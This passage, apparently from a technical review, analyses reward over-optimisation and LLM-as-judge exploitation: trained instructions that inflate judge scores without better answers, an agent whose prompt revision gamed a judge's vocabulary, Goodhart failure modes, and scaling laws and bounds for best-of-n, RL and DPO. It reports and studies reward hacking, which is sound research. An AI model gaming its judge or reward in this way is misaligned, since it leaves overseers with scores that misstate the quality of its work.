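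The paper pools these figures, so declines elsewhere could in principle mask a rise in Command R7B's maths accuracy, but that rise would have to be large. Suppose the judge typically gives a wrong maths answer 2 and a right one 9. Raising the average score by 3.08 points over 20 questions would then take about nine more right answers. That would raise the pooled accuracy by around 7 percentage points unless accuracy fell for the other models or on the reasoning questions, but the pooled figure fell slightly. The judge had the correct solutions when it graded these questions, yet it gave higher marks to answers that were no more often right overall.

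The remaining topics have no answer key, so annotators rated Command R7B's answers on the judge's 1–10 scale without knowing which ones the model had written with instructions. The average rating was 6.22 without instructions and 6.24 with them, from 240 ratings in each condition. The annotators also labelled each answer Poor, Fair or Good, and they chose Good for 118 answers without instructions and 113 with them.

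How large a real improvement could 240 ratings have missed? The answer depends on how widely the ratings vary, which Alazraki and colleagues don't report. Assume a standard deviation of 2.5 points. This is about what the labels imply if Poor answers averaged 3, Fair ones 5.5 and Good ones 8.5, values that reproduce the 6.22. If all the ratings were independent, the 95% margin on the difference between the two averages would be

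$$1.96 \times 2.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{240}} \approx 0.45$$

The true change in human ratings could then lie anywhere from about −0.43 to +0.47. But MT-Bench has only 160 questions, so some answers must have received more than one rating, or some questions more than one answer, and the ratings can't all be independent. If three annotators each rated the same 80 answers and agreed as closely as the reported correlation of 0.78 suggests, 240 ratings would carry about as much information as 94 independent ones, and the margin would widen to 0.7. However, both conditions used the same questions, which removes some of the variation due to difficulty. If that halved the variance of the difference, the margin would fall to about 0.5.

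So the human study could have missed a real gain of roughly half a point, which is most of the 0.64-point gain in the judge's scores. On their own, the human ratings are weaker evidence than their near-identical averages suggest. They are more convincing alongside the accuracy results, because maths and reasoning accounted for nearly three-quarters of Command R7B's gain, and correctness is easiest to check in those topics. Most of the rest came from coding, where nobody ran the code.

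If correctness didn't improve, something else must have raised the scores. Alazraki and colleagues noticed that the maths and reasoning answers written under instructions were more clearly structured, with separate paragraphs and explanatory headings. They suggest that this layout may entirely account for the higher scores, and in their conference slides they extend the explanation to the answers in general. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have removed the headings from the high-scoring answers, or added headings to the ordinary ones, and had the judge grade both versions.

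Clearer layout, such as the headings on the bread answer, may itself count as quality. The annotators could count it, since their guidelines asked for overall quality, including correctness where it applied. But their average score rose by only 0.02, so either they did not value the layout or they valued it too little for a study of this size to detect.

### What the experiment recovered

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* concludes in its abstract that human preferences "can be reverse engineered effectively". The reasoning is that developers train judges to predict what people prefer, so a method that finds what raises a judge's score has found something about people. It is fair to treat a judge's scores as predictions of what people prefer when the answers are ordinary, but not when an optimiser has selected the answers for their scores, because selection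 favours answers that the judge overrates.

The human ratings do not support the conclusion that the prompt writer learned what people prefer. For Command R7B, the judge's average score exceeded the human average by 1.07 points before training and by 1.69 points afterwards. The experiment recovered behaviour that this judge and several others reward.

The trained instructions exploit the judge without explaining what it prefers. Those from the Command pipelines are readable and mostly give general advice on planning and structuring an answer. Those from Llama are repetitive, and they became meaningless strings of characters when the prompt writer did not see the question. These strings still raised the scores, while random strings of the same length did not, so training had found something that works on the frozen model, but a reader could not infer a preference from them. The rubrics that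 OpenAI recovered with ARGO had to predict a reward model's choices on new pairs, but these instructions were never tested that way.

The paper's title can reasonably be defended. The annotators were machine-learning experts who gave each answer a mark, while the preferences that judges learn from often come from ordinary users choosing between two answers. Those users may well like headings and orderly steps. In the data that Findeis and colleagues examined, annotators tended to choose answers with numbered lists. The prompt writer may therefore have recovered a preference that many users share but these experts do not. Showing users both versions of each answer, unlabelled, would settle the matter, and MT-Bench would need only 160 comparisons. Until someone does that, the result supports a claim about judges, but it remains open whether the claim about people is true.

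The finding has other limits. People rated only the answers from Command R7B, the weakest of the three models. For the other two, the evidence that quality did not change is the pooled accuracy figure, which covers a quarter of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B started with the highest score and gained the least. There are at least three possible reasons: its scores had less room to rise, it may have been skilled enough that instructions could change less, and Alazraki and colleagues tuned the training settings only on the Command R7B pipeline. They expect more tuning to raise Llama's score further.

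All five judges, counting GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer judges that reason at length do better. The prompt writer also had less freedom than a policy trained directly on a judge would have, because an unchanged model still wrote every answer. Still, even a 0.35-point gain is a problem for anyone comparing models on a leaderboard, because it moved Command R from 7.83 to 8.18, above the 8.06 scored by a model twice its size.

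### Later experiments with optimised prompts

The closest experiments from 2026 have a language model repeatedly revise a prompt in response to a judge's feedback, instead of updating a prompt writer's weights. They also change the task and the judges, so none is a replication, but they are relevant to whether instructions tuned to a judge ever produce better work.

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, found some signs that prompts tuned on one judge's feedback also earn higher scores from another. They optimised prompts for four models on questions from Swiss law exams, using either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). Scores on 2,541 test questions rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100. Prompts tuned with the lenient judge gained 3.5 to 12.1 points from the strict judge, and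 prompts tuned with the strict judge gained 1.0 to 5.8 points from the lenient one. For three of the four models, the strict judge gave higher scores to the prompts tuned with the lenient judge than to those tuned on its own feedback. That is hard to explain if each prompt merely fitted one judge's quirks, though a preference shared by both judges would still explain it.

To check whether the legal content had improved along with the scores, Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains. They judged the new answers more detailed and legally plausible, and found one case where the original prompt's wording had kept the model from the correct answer. Fixing such wording could plausibly produce a real improvement, because the original prompt was modelled on guidance for law students and had room for improvement. But ten questions is a small sample, and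 choosing the largest gains favours questions where the original answer happened to be poor. All the new answers were also longer. A blind reading of randomly chosen pairs would be much better evidence.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) provides contrary evidence from software. It describes an agent system that revised its own prompts, with judges grading its work on code. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that one revision raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Nothing in the revision history had pointed the optimiser to the judge's sensitivity to particular words, but the scores were enough for it to find and use that sensitivity, as they were for the prompt writer.

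This was one incident in one system, but quality was checked more directly than in the MT-Bench result, on the actual job of finding defects. That makes it hard to argue that the new wording was a real improvement. The developers then tried to fix the judge by rewriting its prompt over six rounds, using expert labels for 54 code repositories. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that this failed too, and that the tuning fitted the judge to the ten calibration cases instead of to human judgement more generally.

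*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for an agent that searches for sources and writes up what it finds. On 12 held-out tasks, optimising the prompt raised the combined score by 0.069 with judges from the model family used in the optimisation, and by 0.129 with a judge from another family. A human annotator checked 48 pairs and agreed with 80% of the original judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The judge's errors were mildly lenient.

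These judges checked whether a source supports a claim, which is a narrower task than grading an answer from 1 to 10. The question has a fairly definite answer, so layout and tone are less likely to affect the score. However, the human check tested the judges' decisions, not whether readers found the optimised reports better than the originals. Agreement from a second model family doesn't show that they did, because Command R7B's answers also scored higher with judges from two other companies while the average human rating didn't change.

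## How score and quality separate as optimisation increases

The prompt-writing experiment compared the judge's scores with human ratings only before and after training. Two points can't show whether harder optimisation would have produced better, worse or equally good answers. To find out, researchers have to measure score and quality repeatedly as optimisation increases.

The usual expectation comes from Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies how the measure fails, or whether progress towards the underlying goal reverses or merely stops.

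### Four ways a score can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional failure comes from random error in the score. If four answers to the bread question are equally good but a reward model scores them 1.3, 2.3, 0.4 and 1.9, best-of-n keeps the second, which is the one the reward model overrates most. When the answers do differ in quality, choosing the highest score favours both better answers and errors that raise the score.

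Extremal failure occurs when optimisation moves the policy outside the range in which the score tracked quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is better without limit. A policy can then write answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies do this in other experiments. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

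In causal failure, score and quality are correlated only because a third factor raises both. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model that scores length will rank ordinary answers fairly well. But padding adds length without adding information, so even a little of it raises the score without improving the answer. In extremal failure, by contrast, longer answers really are better up to a point. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to pad, whereas best-of-n can only choose among answers the policy already writes, and the longer ones tend to be more informative.

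Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. A developer who knows which judge ranks a leaderboard can tune a model to that judge. A capable enough policy might also work out how its judge behaves and manipulate it deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

### Random errors in the score

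The regressional case has an exact solution. Let $Q$ be an answer's quality, $E$ the judge's error and $S = Q + E$ the score, with $Q$ and $E$ both measured from their averages. Suppose $Q$ and $E$ are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Swapping them would make no difference to the score, so for any given score $s$ they have the same expected value. The two expected values add up to $s$, so each is $s/2$, which means that on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality.

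If the variances differ, the real share is quality's share of the total variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2} \, s$$

The share of a gain in score that reflects better quality is 80% when the error variance is a quarter of the variance in quality, and 25% when the error variance is three times the variance in quality.

Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has a score about 2.5 points above average and quality about 1.25 points above average. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, these figures rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and quality nearly doubles, but the answers still improve. A widening gap therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has become harmful.

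Under these assumptions quality never falls, because some of the gain in score is always real. A constant error does even less damage because, as Wahi points out, it leaves the ranking unchanged. If researchers see quality fall, there must be another kind of failure, or the errors must break the assumptions. For example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimisation can do harm when very large errors are common enough.

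The same arithmetic applies to the prompt writer. If random error were the judge's only flaw and half of Command R7B's 0.64-point gain were real, human ratings would have risen by about 0.32, assuming a point means the same on both scales. The human study was too small to rule out a rise that large, so the unchanged accuracy is better evidence than the human ratings that the judge had other flaws.

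### Curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure over-optimisation carefully. Their reference judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its score as quality. They used a policy to generate 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the answer with the higher reference score in each pair as the winner. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each reward model and tracked the reference judge's score during optimisation.

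The reward model's score kept rising, while the reference judge's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the reference score. Both use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of how far the policy has moved. With $R$ as the gain in quality,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

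The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the training objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the judge's flaws reduce that gain.

Quality peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so quality peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$. It returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha / \beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a gain of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

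These curves can be illustrated with invented constants. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples and gives a gain of one standard deviation of the reference judge's scores. By $d = 4$, or 16 nats, the gain has fallen to zero, but reaching that point would take about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, quality peaks at $d \approx 2.72$, or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36 standard deviations, and returns to its starting level only at about 55 nats.

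Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support because they chose it after seeing all the data. It also can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

These curves are averages over many questions, and the curves for single questions are much less regular. For one riddle, whose answer is a sponge, the reward model chose the correct answer from 10 samples but a wrong one from 30,000. The reference judge scored the wrong answer 0.55 and the correct one 0.48, so by its measure quality had improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't measure differences between the reference judge and what people actually want. For human readers, the peak could come earlier than it does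 in these curves.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and to do the same harm. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can affect both. A divergence of 10 nats therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted quality against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher quality.

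### Judge size, data and policy size

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger reward models led to better answers. As the reward model grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed, so the benefit of a larger reward model came almost entirely from the lower $\beta$. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 20.

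Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to extremal failure. As the policy changes, its answers look less like those the reward model learned from, and a larger reward model may score unfamiliar answers more accurately. They attribute part of the earlier gap between score and quality to random error. Both explanations fit the curves but remain interpretations, because the experiment didn't separate the kinds of failure.

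More comparisons also helped, though the constants showed no simple pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

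Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between score and quality was also nearly the same. This was surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find a judge's flaws sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but it started at a higher quality. These results are only partly reassuring, because the study compared just two sizes and both models were far weaker than current ones.

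The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of what a developer gains by collecting new feedback and retraining the judge. Suppose the developer divides the distance $d$ equally among $k$ judges, each trained on fresh comparisons. Adding up $k$ gains over distances of $d/k$ gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

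With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 2.72$, the gain is 1.36 with one judge, 2.30 with two and 3.24 with four. The second judge adds as much as the third and fourth together. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same after each retraining and that the distances can be summed. It must fail for large $k$, because each step becomes too short for the formula to apply. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same general pattern, in which repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains.

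### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), don't train a reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The change in an answer's log-probability serves as its score, so the policy also acts as the judge.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, which don't use a separate judge. The models had 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the task was to summarise Reddit posts. Quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the limit on the divergence was loose, models often performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the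 data.

One cause is that the comparisons put few constraints on the policy. Suppose one annotator prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A. Training on these two comparisons constrains the relative probability of A and B but not how likely either should be, so the policy can move nearly all its probability to a third answer that nobody has compared with anything. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

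Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits these results well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in $d$, as in Gao's best-of-n formula, fits about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall but don't establish its exact form.

Smaller models declined sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. Gao found that policy size made little difference but that larger judges hold up better. In DPO a larger policy is also a larger judge, which may explain why policy size mattered here.

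### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain from a simplified model:

$$\text{gain in quality} \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, in nats, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. In the model, each answer's quality is drawn independently from a normal distribution, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy can use the comparisons to choose among the relevant answers.

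The proof establishes two limits, and the smaller one applies. The first comes from the divergence. A policy that ignores quality gets an average answer. Concentrating on a fraction $e^{-K}$ of its answers costs about $K$ nats, and even the best such fraction of a normal distribution lies only about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues make this exact with an inequality that holds for every positive $t$:

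$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy's best estimate for those is the average. Its gain can't exceed that of the best among roughly $2pM$ random draws, which is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. This holds however the developer uses the comparisons, so a better reward model could not beat the limit under these assumptions. It also holds when annotators make random errors.

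The table below uses an invented value of $p = 0.001$. The last two columns give the KL divergence at which the data become the tighter limit and the number of samples at which best-of-n reaches that divergence.

| Comparisons | Data limit on the gain | KL divergence (nats) | Samples in best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.0σ | 1.9 | 18 |
| 30,000 | 2.9σ | 4.1 | 165 |
| 300,000 | 3.6σ | 6.4 | about 1,600 |
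| 3 million | 4.2σ | 8.7 | about 16,000 |

Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit by only 0.6σ and supports just 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$. A smaller $K$ leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The theorem supports the first half of this advice better than the second. It caps the gain, but it doesn't predict that quality will fall once $K$ is too large. In the model, an ideal policy treats answers it has no information about as average and leaves the rest of its KL budget unused. A real reward model scores even answers unlike anything in its training data. The decline in quality comes from optimising the policy for these unsupported scores, which the theorem leaves out.

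*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a closely related model that does predict a decline. In it, an agent maximises a proxy that carries limited information about the true goal. Unless the amount of information is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that ignores the proxy. But for any amount of information, the agent can beat the starting level if its capabilities are limited enough. Both models imply that a better-informed judge raises the limit on useful optimisation, but they differ on what happens beyond that limit.

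Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference judge. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels for up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average quality reached at any number of samples. They also reweighted the sampled answers by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

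Peak quality grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, $M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward models, a curve based on the predicted form, $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training sizes, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise to the labels, $\log M$ fitted these models slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The predicted form had a small but statistically significant lead for the larger reward models. The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root.

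The model fits impressively well given how unrealistic it is. It treats answers as independent, so learning that one explanation of staling is good gives the policy no information about a paraphrase of it. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, and $p$ is only a crude substitute for this. The model also assumes that scores are normally distributed, but the reference judge's scores weren't.

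The experiment also leaves practical questions open. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the results don't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. They fitted the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurred, so the advice about $K$ has only indirect support. They also didn't train a policy, since both methods select from answers that a fixed model had already written.

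### When quality doesn't rise and then fall

As optimisation against a flawed judge increases, quality can rise and then fall, which is how over-optimisation is often drawn, but it can also improve steadily or decline from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for best-of-n, the pattern depends on where in the score range the judge makes its mistakes.

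We can see why by dividing a policy's answers, ranked by score, into the bottom 50%, the next 45% and the top 5%. With $n$ samples, the chance that the highest-scoring one comes from the bottom half is $0.5^n$, because every sample has to fall there. The chance that it comes from the top 5% is $1 - 0.95^n$. Multiplying each group's chance by its share of good answers and adding the results gives the probability that best-of-n returns a good answer. The table gives this probability for four invented judges.

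| Shape | Good answers in bottom 50% / next 45% / top 5% | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 20% / 60% / 80% | 41% | 61% | 71% | 78% |
| Rise, then fall | 20% / 60% / 0% | 37% | 46% | 26% | 5% |
| Immediate decline | 60% / 40% / 0% | 48% | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| Fall, then rise | 60% / 20% / 80% | 43% | 34% | 54% | 75% |

A fifth of the first judge's top-scoring answers are bad, but more optimisation still helps. The second judge is equally accurate on the bottom 95% of answers. Its mistakes in the top 5% hardly matter for a single sample but determine the result for 50, because at least one of the 50 is very likely to land there. The average score rises with $n$ for all four judges, so a developer who watches only the score can't tell them apart.

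Khalaf and colleagues present these four shapes as the only possibilities, which is true if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. With real judges, it may change direction more than once. For example, if a judge overrates most of its top 1% of answers but correctly identifies the best 0.01%, quality could rise, fall and rise again.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score equal to quality except at the top of the range, where higher scores meant lower quality. As the number of samples grew, the quality of best-of-n's choices rose and then fell. When only the top 5% of answers were affected, a softer rule that sometimes chose lower-scoring answers gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. Tuning this rule correctly required quality measurements for a sample of answers, which a developer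 would have to get from people or a reference judge.

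## Why an accurate judge can still be a poor target

Developers usually compare judges by accuracy, the share of answer pairs for which the judge gives the better answer the higher score, on a test set that stays the same however hard anyone optimises. Optimisation selects the answers that the judge scores highest, so the judge needs to be right about those in particular, but it can be wrong about most of them even if it is right about nearly all ordinary answers.

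Suppose a judge ranks answers to the bread question perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 is worthless and gets the top score. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the judge's accuracy is about 99.8%. If ordinary mistakes had already lowered its accuracy to 90%, the flaw would lower it to about 89.8%. Chance alone typically moves measured accuracy on a 1,000-pair test set by about a point, which would hide the drop.

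If one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it worthless but earns it the judge's highest score, best-of-n returns a worthless answer whenever at least one of the n samples has that flaw. This happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. With the same judge, that is 1.6% for 16 samples, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000.

The flaw can also dominate under a KL penalty. Suppose the worthless answer scores one point more than all the others, which tie. The exact solution of the penalised objective then raises the worthless answer's share from 0.1% to 0.7% when $\beta$ is 0.5, and to 96% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

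Actual training may stop long before it reaches that solution. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified policy that gives each answer a number, its logit, and converts these logits into probabilities. Each logit rises at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score. The logit of a worthless answer with probability 0.001 and an advantage of 1 therefore rises a tenth as fast as that of a decent answer with probability 0.1 and an advantage of 0.1.

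Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable answers hardly affect a training run of a given length. But the probability threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of the run. The proof also covers only a single prompt, whereas a real policy may learn to exploit a flaw on one prompt and then exploit it on thousands of others. Still, the one-in-1,000 flaw is a much more immediate danger to best-of-1,000 sampling than to a short training run.

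A judge's accuracy can also change as the answers it grades change. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that accepted 32% of wrong answers at first but 83% after the model writing them got stronger. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests understate exploitable errors for this reason, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

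Judges do not always deteriorate this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's scores with an answer key on all 25,600 samples from each training run. The judge's stated probabilities differed from the true share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points on average, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The policy had only 1.7 billion parameters and the questions had definite answers, so it probably had less room to exploit the judge than a large model writing essays would.

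### What a good average can guarantee

Goodhart's law is a reason to expect trouble from optimizing a proxy, but it doesn't specify how good the proxy must be to avoid it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy that can never be hacked must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

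A judge that ranks every answer correctly can still be a poor target, because a policy is a distribution over answers. Suppose answers A, B and C have quality 2, 1 and 0, and a judge scores them 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that always gives B averages 1.5 in score and 1 in quality. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 1.2 in both. The first policy therefore gets the higher average score despite its lower average quality.

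This is an instance of a general argument. Mixing the best and worst answers in different proportions produces policies at every level in between. Always giving B matches the mixture with 75% A on score, but the mixture with 50% A on quality. Score and quality therefore rank B and any mixture between those two in opposite orders. The proxy avoids such reversals only if, for every policy, the same mixture matches it on both score and quality, which makes the proxy equivalent to the true reward.

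Considering only a finite list of policies can help. In the cleaning-robot example, if each policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, a proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom never reverses the policies' true order. Considering only policies with near-maximal proxy scores, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help.

The theorem assumes a finite environment. It rules out a guarantee against harm, but it doesn't show that harm will occur. A reversal counts even if the two policies differ trivially in quality, or if one is excellent but has a low score, so optimisation would be unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict.

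Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a result about the size of the loss. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the judge's mean squared error over the starting policy's answers. Let $C$ measure how narrowly a better target policy concentrates on some of those answers. If the target draws only from the best one in 1,000, $C$ is 1,000. For any method of choosing answers with the judge's help, there is a case in which the chosen answer falls short of the target by at least

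$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \, \varepsilon^2}$$

If a judge is wrong by one point on 0.1% of answers and exact on the rest, its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001. The shortfall can then be at least 0.25 points against a target that draws from the best one in 1,000 answers, but only 0.03 points against one that draws from the best one in 16. The same average error can therefore cause a larger shortfall when the developer selects more narrowly. These figures assume the worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage, so a particular judge may do far better.

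Staying close to the starting policy doesn't always prevent the problem either. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that DPO and related methods can settle on poor answers that appear so rarely in the comparisons that statistical error makes them look good. This can happen even when the best available policy is close to the starting one.

### From correlation to a penalty

Let $r$ be the correlation between score and quality that Laidlaw and colleagues require under the starting policy. If we measure score and quality in standard deviations from their averages, the score equals $r$ times the quality plus an error of size $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This error is uncorrelated with quality under the starting policy, but a new policy can favour exactly the answers whose errors are large and positive. How much it can gain from them depends on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

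$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

Subtracting the largest possible contribution from errors gives a lower bound on the change in quality:

$$\Delta Q \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta S - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The table applies this bound to best-of-n, assuming a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed scores. The last column shows what would happen if the judge's errors were purely random. All changes are in standard deviations.

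| Samples | Gain in score | χ² | Lower bound on change in quality | Change if errors are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | +0.44 | +0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.3 | +0.19 | +1.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49 | −2.13 | +2.01 |

A correlation of 0.8 guarantees some improvement with 4 or 16 samples. With 100 samples, a developer who knows only the correlation can't tell whether to expect a large gain or a large loss, because that depends on where the judge's errors are.

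The bound suggests subtracting a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy score during training, with a larger multiple when the correlation is weaker. χ² averages the probability ratio, while KL divergence averages its logarithm. With the same weight in both averages, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes about 1,000 to χ² but only 6.9 to the KL divergence. A χ² penalty is therefore much larger for a policy that concentrates on a rare flaw. However, the developer can't calculate the correlation without measuring quality, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a policy with a positive lower bound exists.

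Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model, with a small reward model as the judge and a larger one as the reference judge. The starting policy scored 16.37 with the reference judge. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. These are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength found.

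The experiment is strong evidence for using a penalty but weak evidence for preferring χ² to KL, because the difference between them, 0.13, is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. Choosing the best penalty strength also relied on the reference judge, which a developer may not have. Laidlaw and colleagues decided not to train on this judge directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

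### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A judge can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor target if its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, attribute this to low reward variance, where reward variance is how much a judge's scores vary across the current policy's answers to a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of a policy-gradient update depends on the gaps between them.

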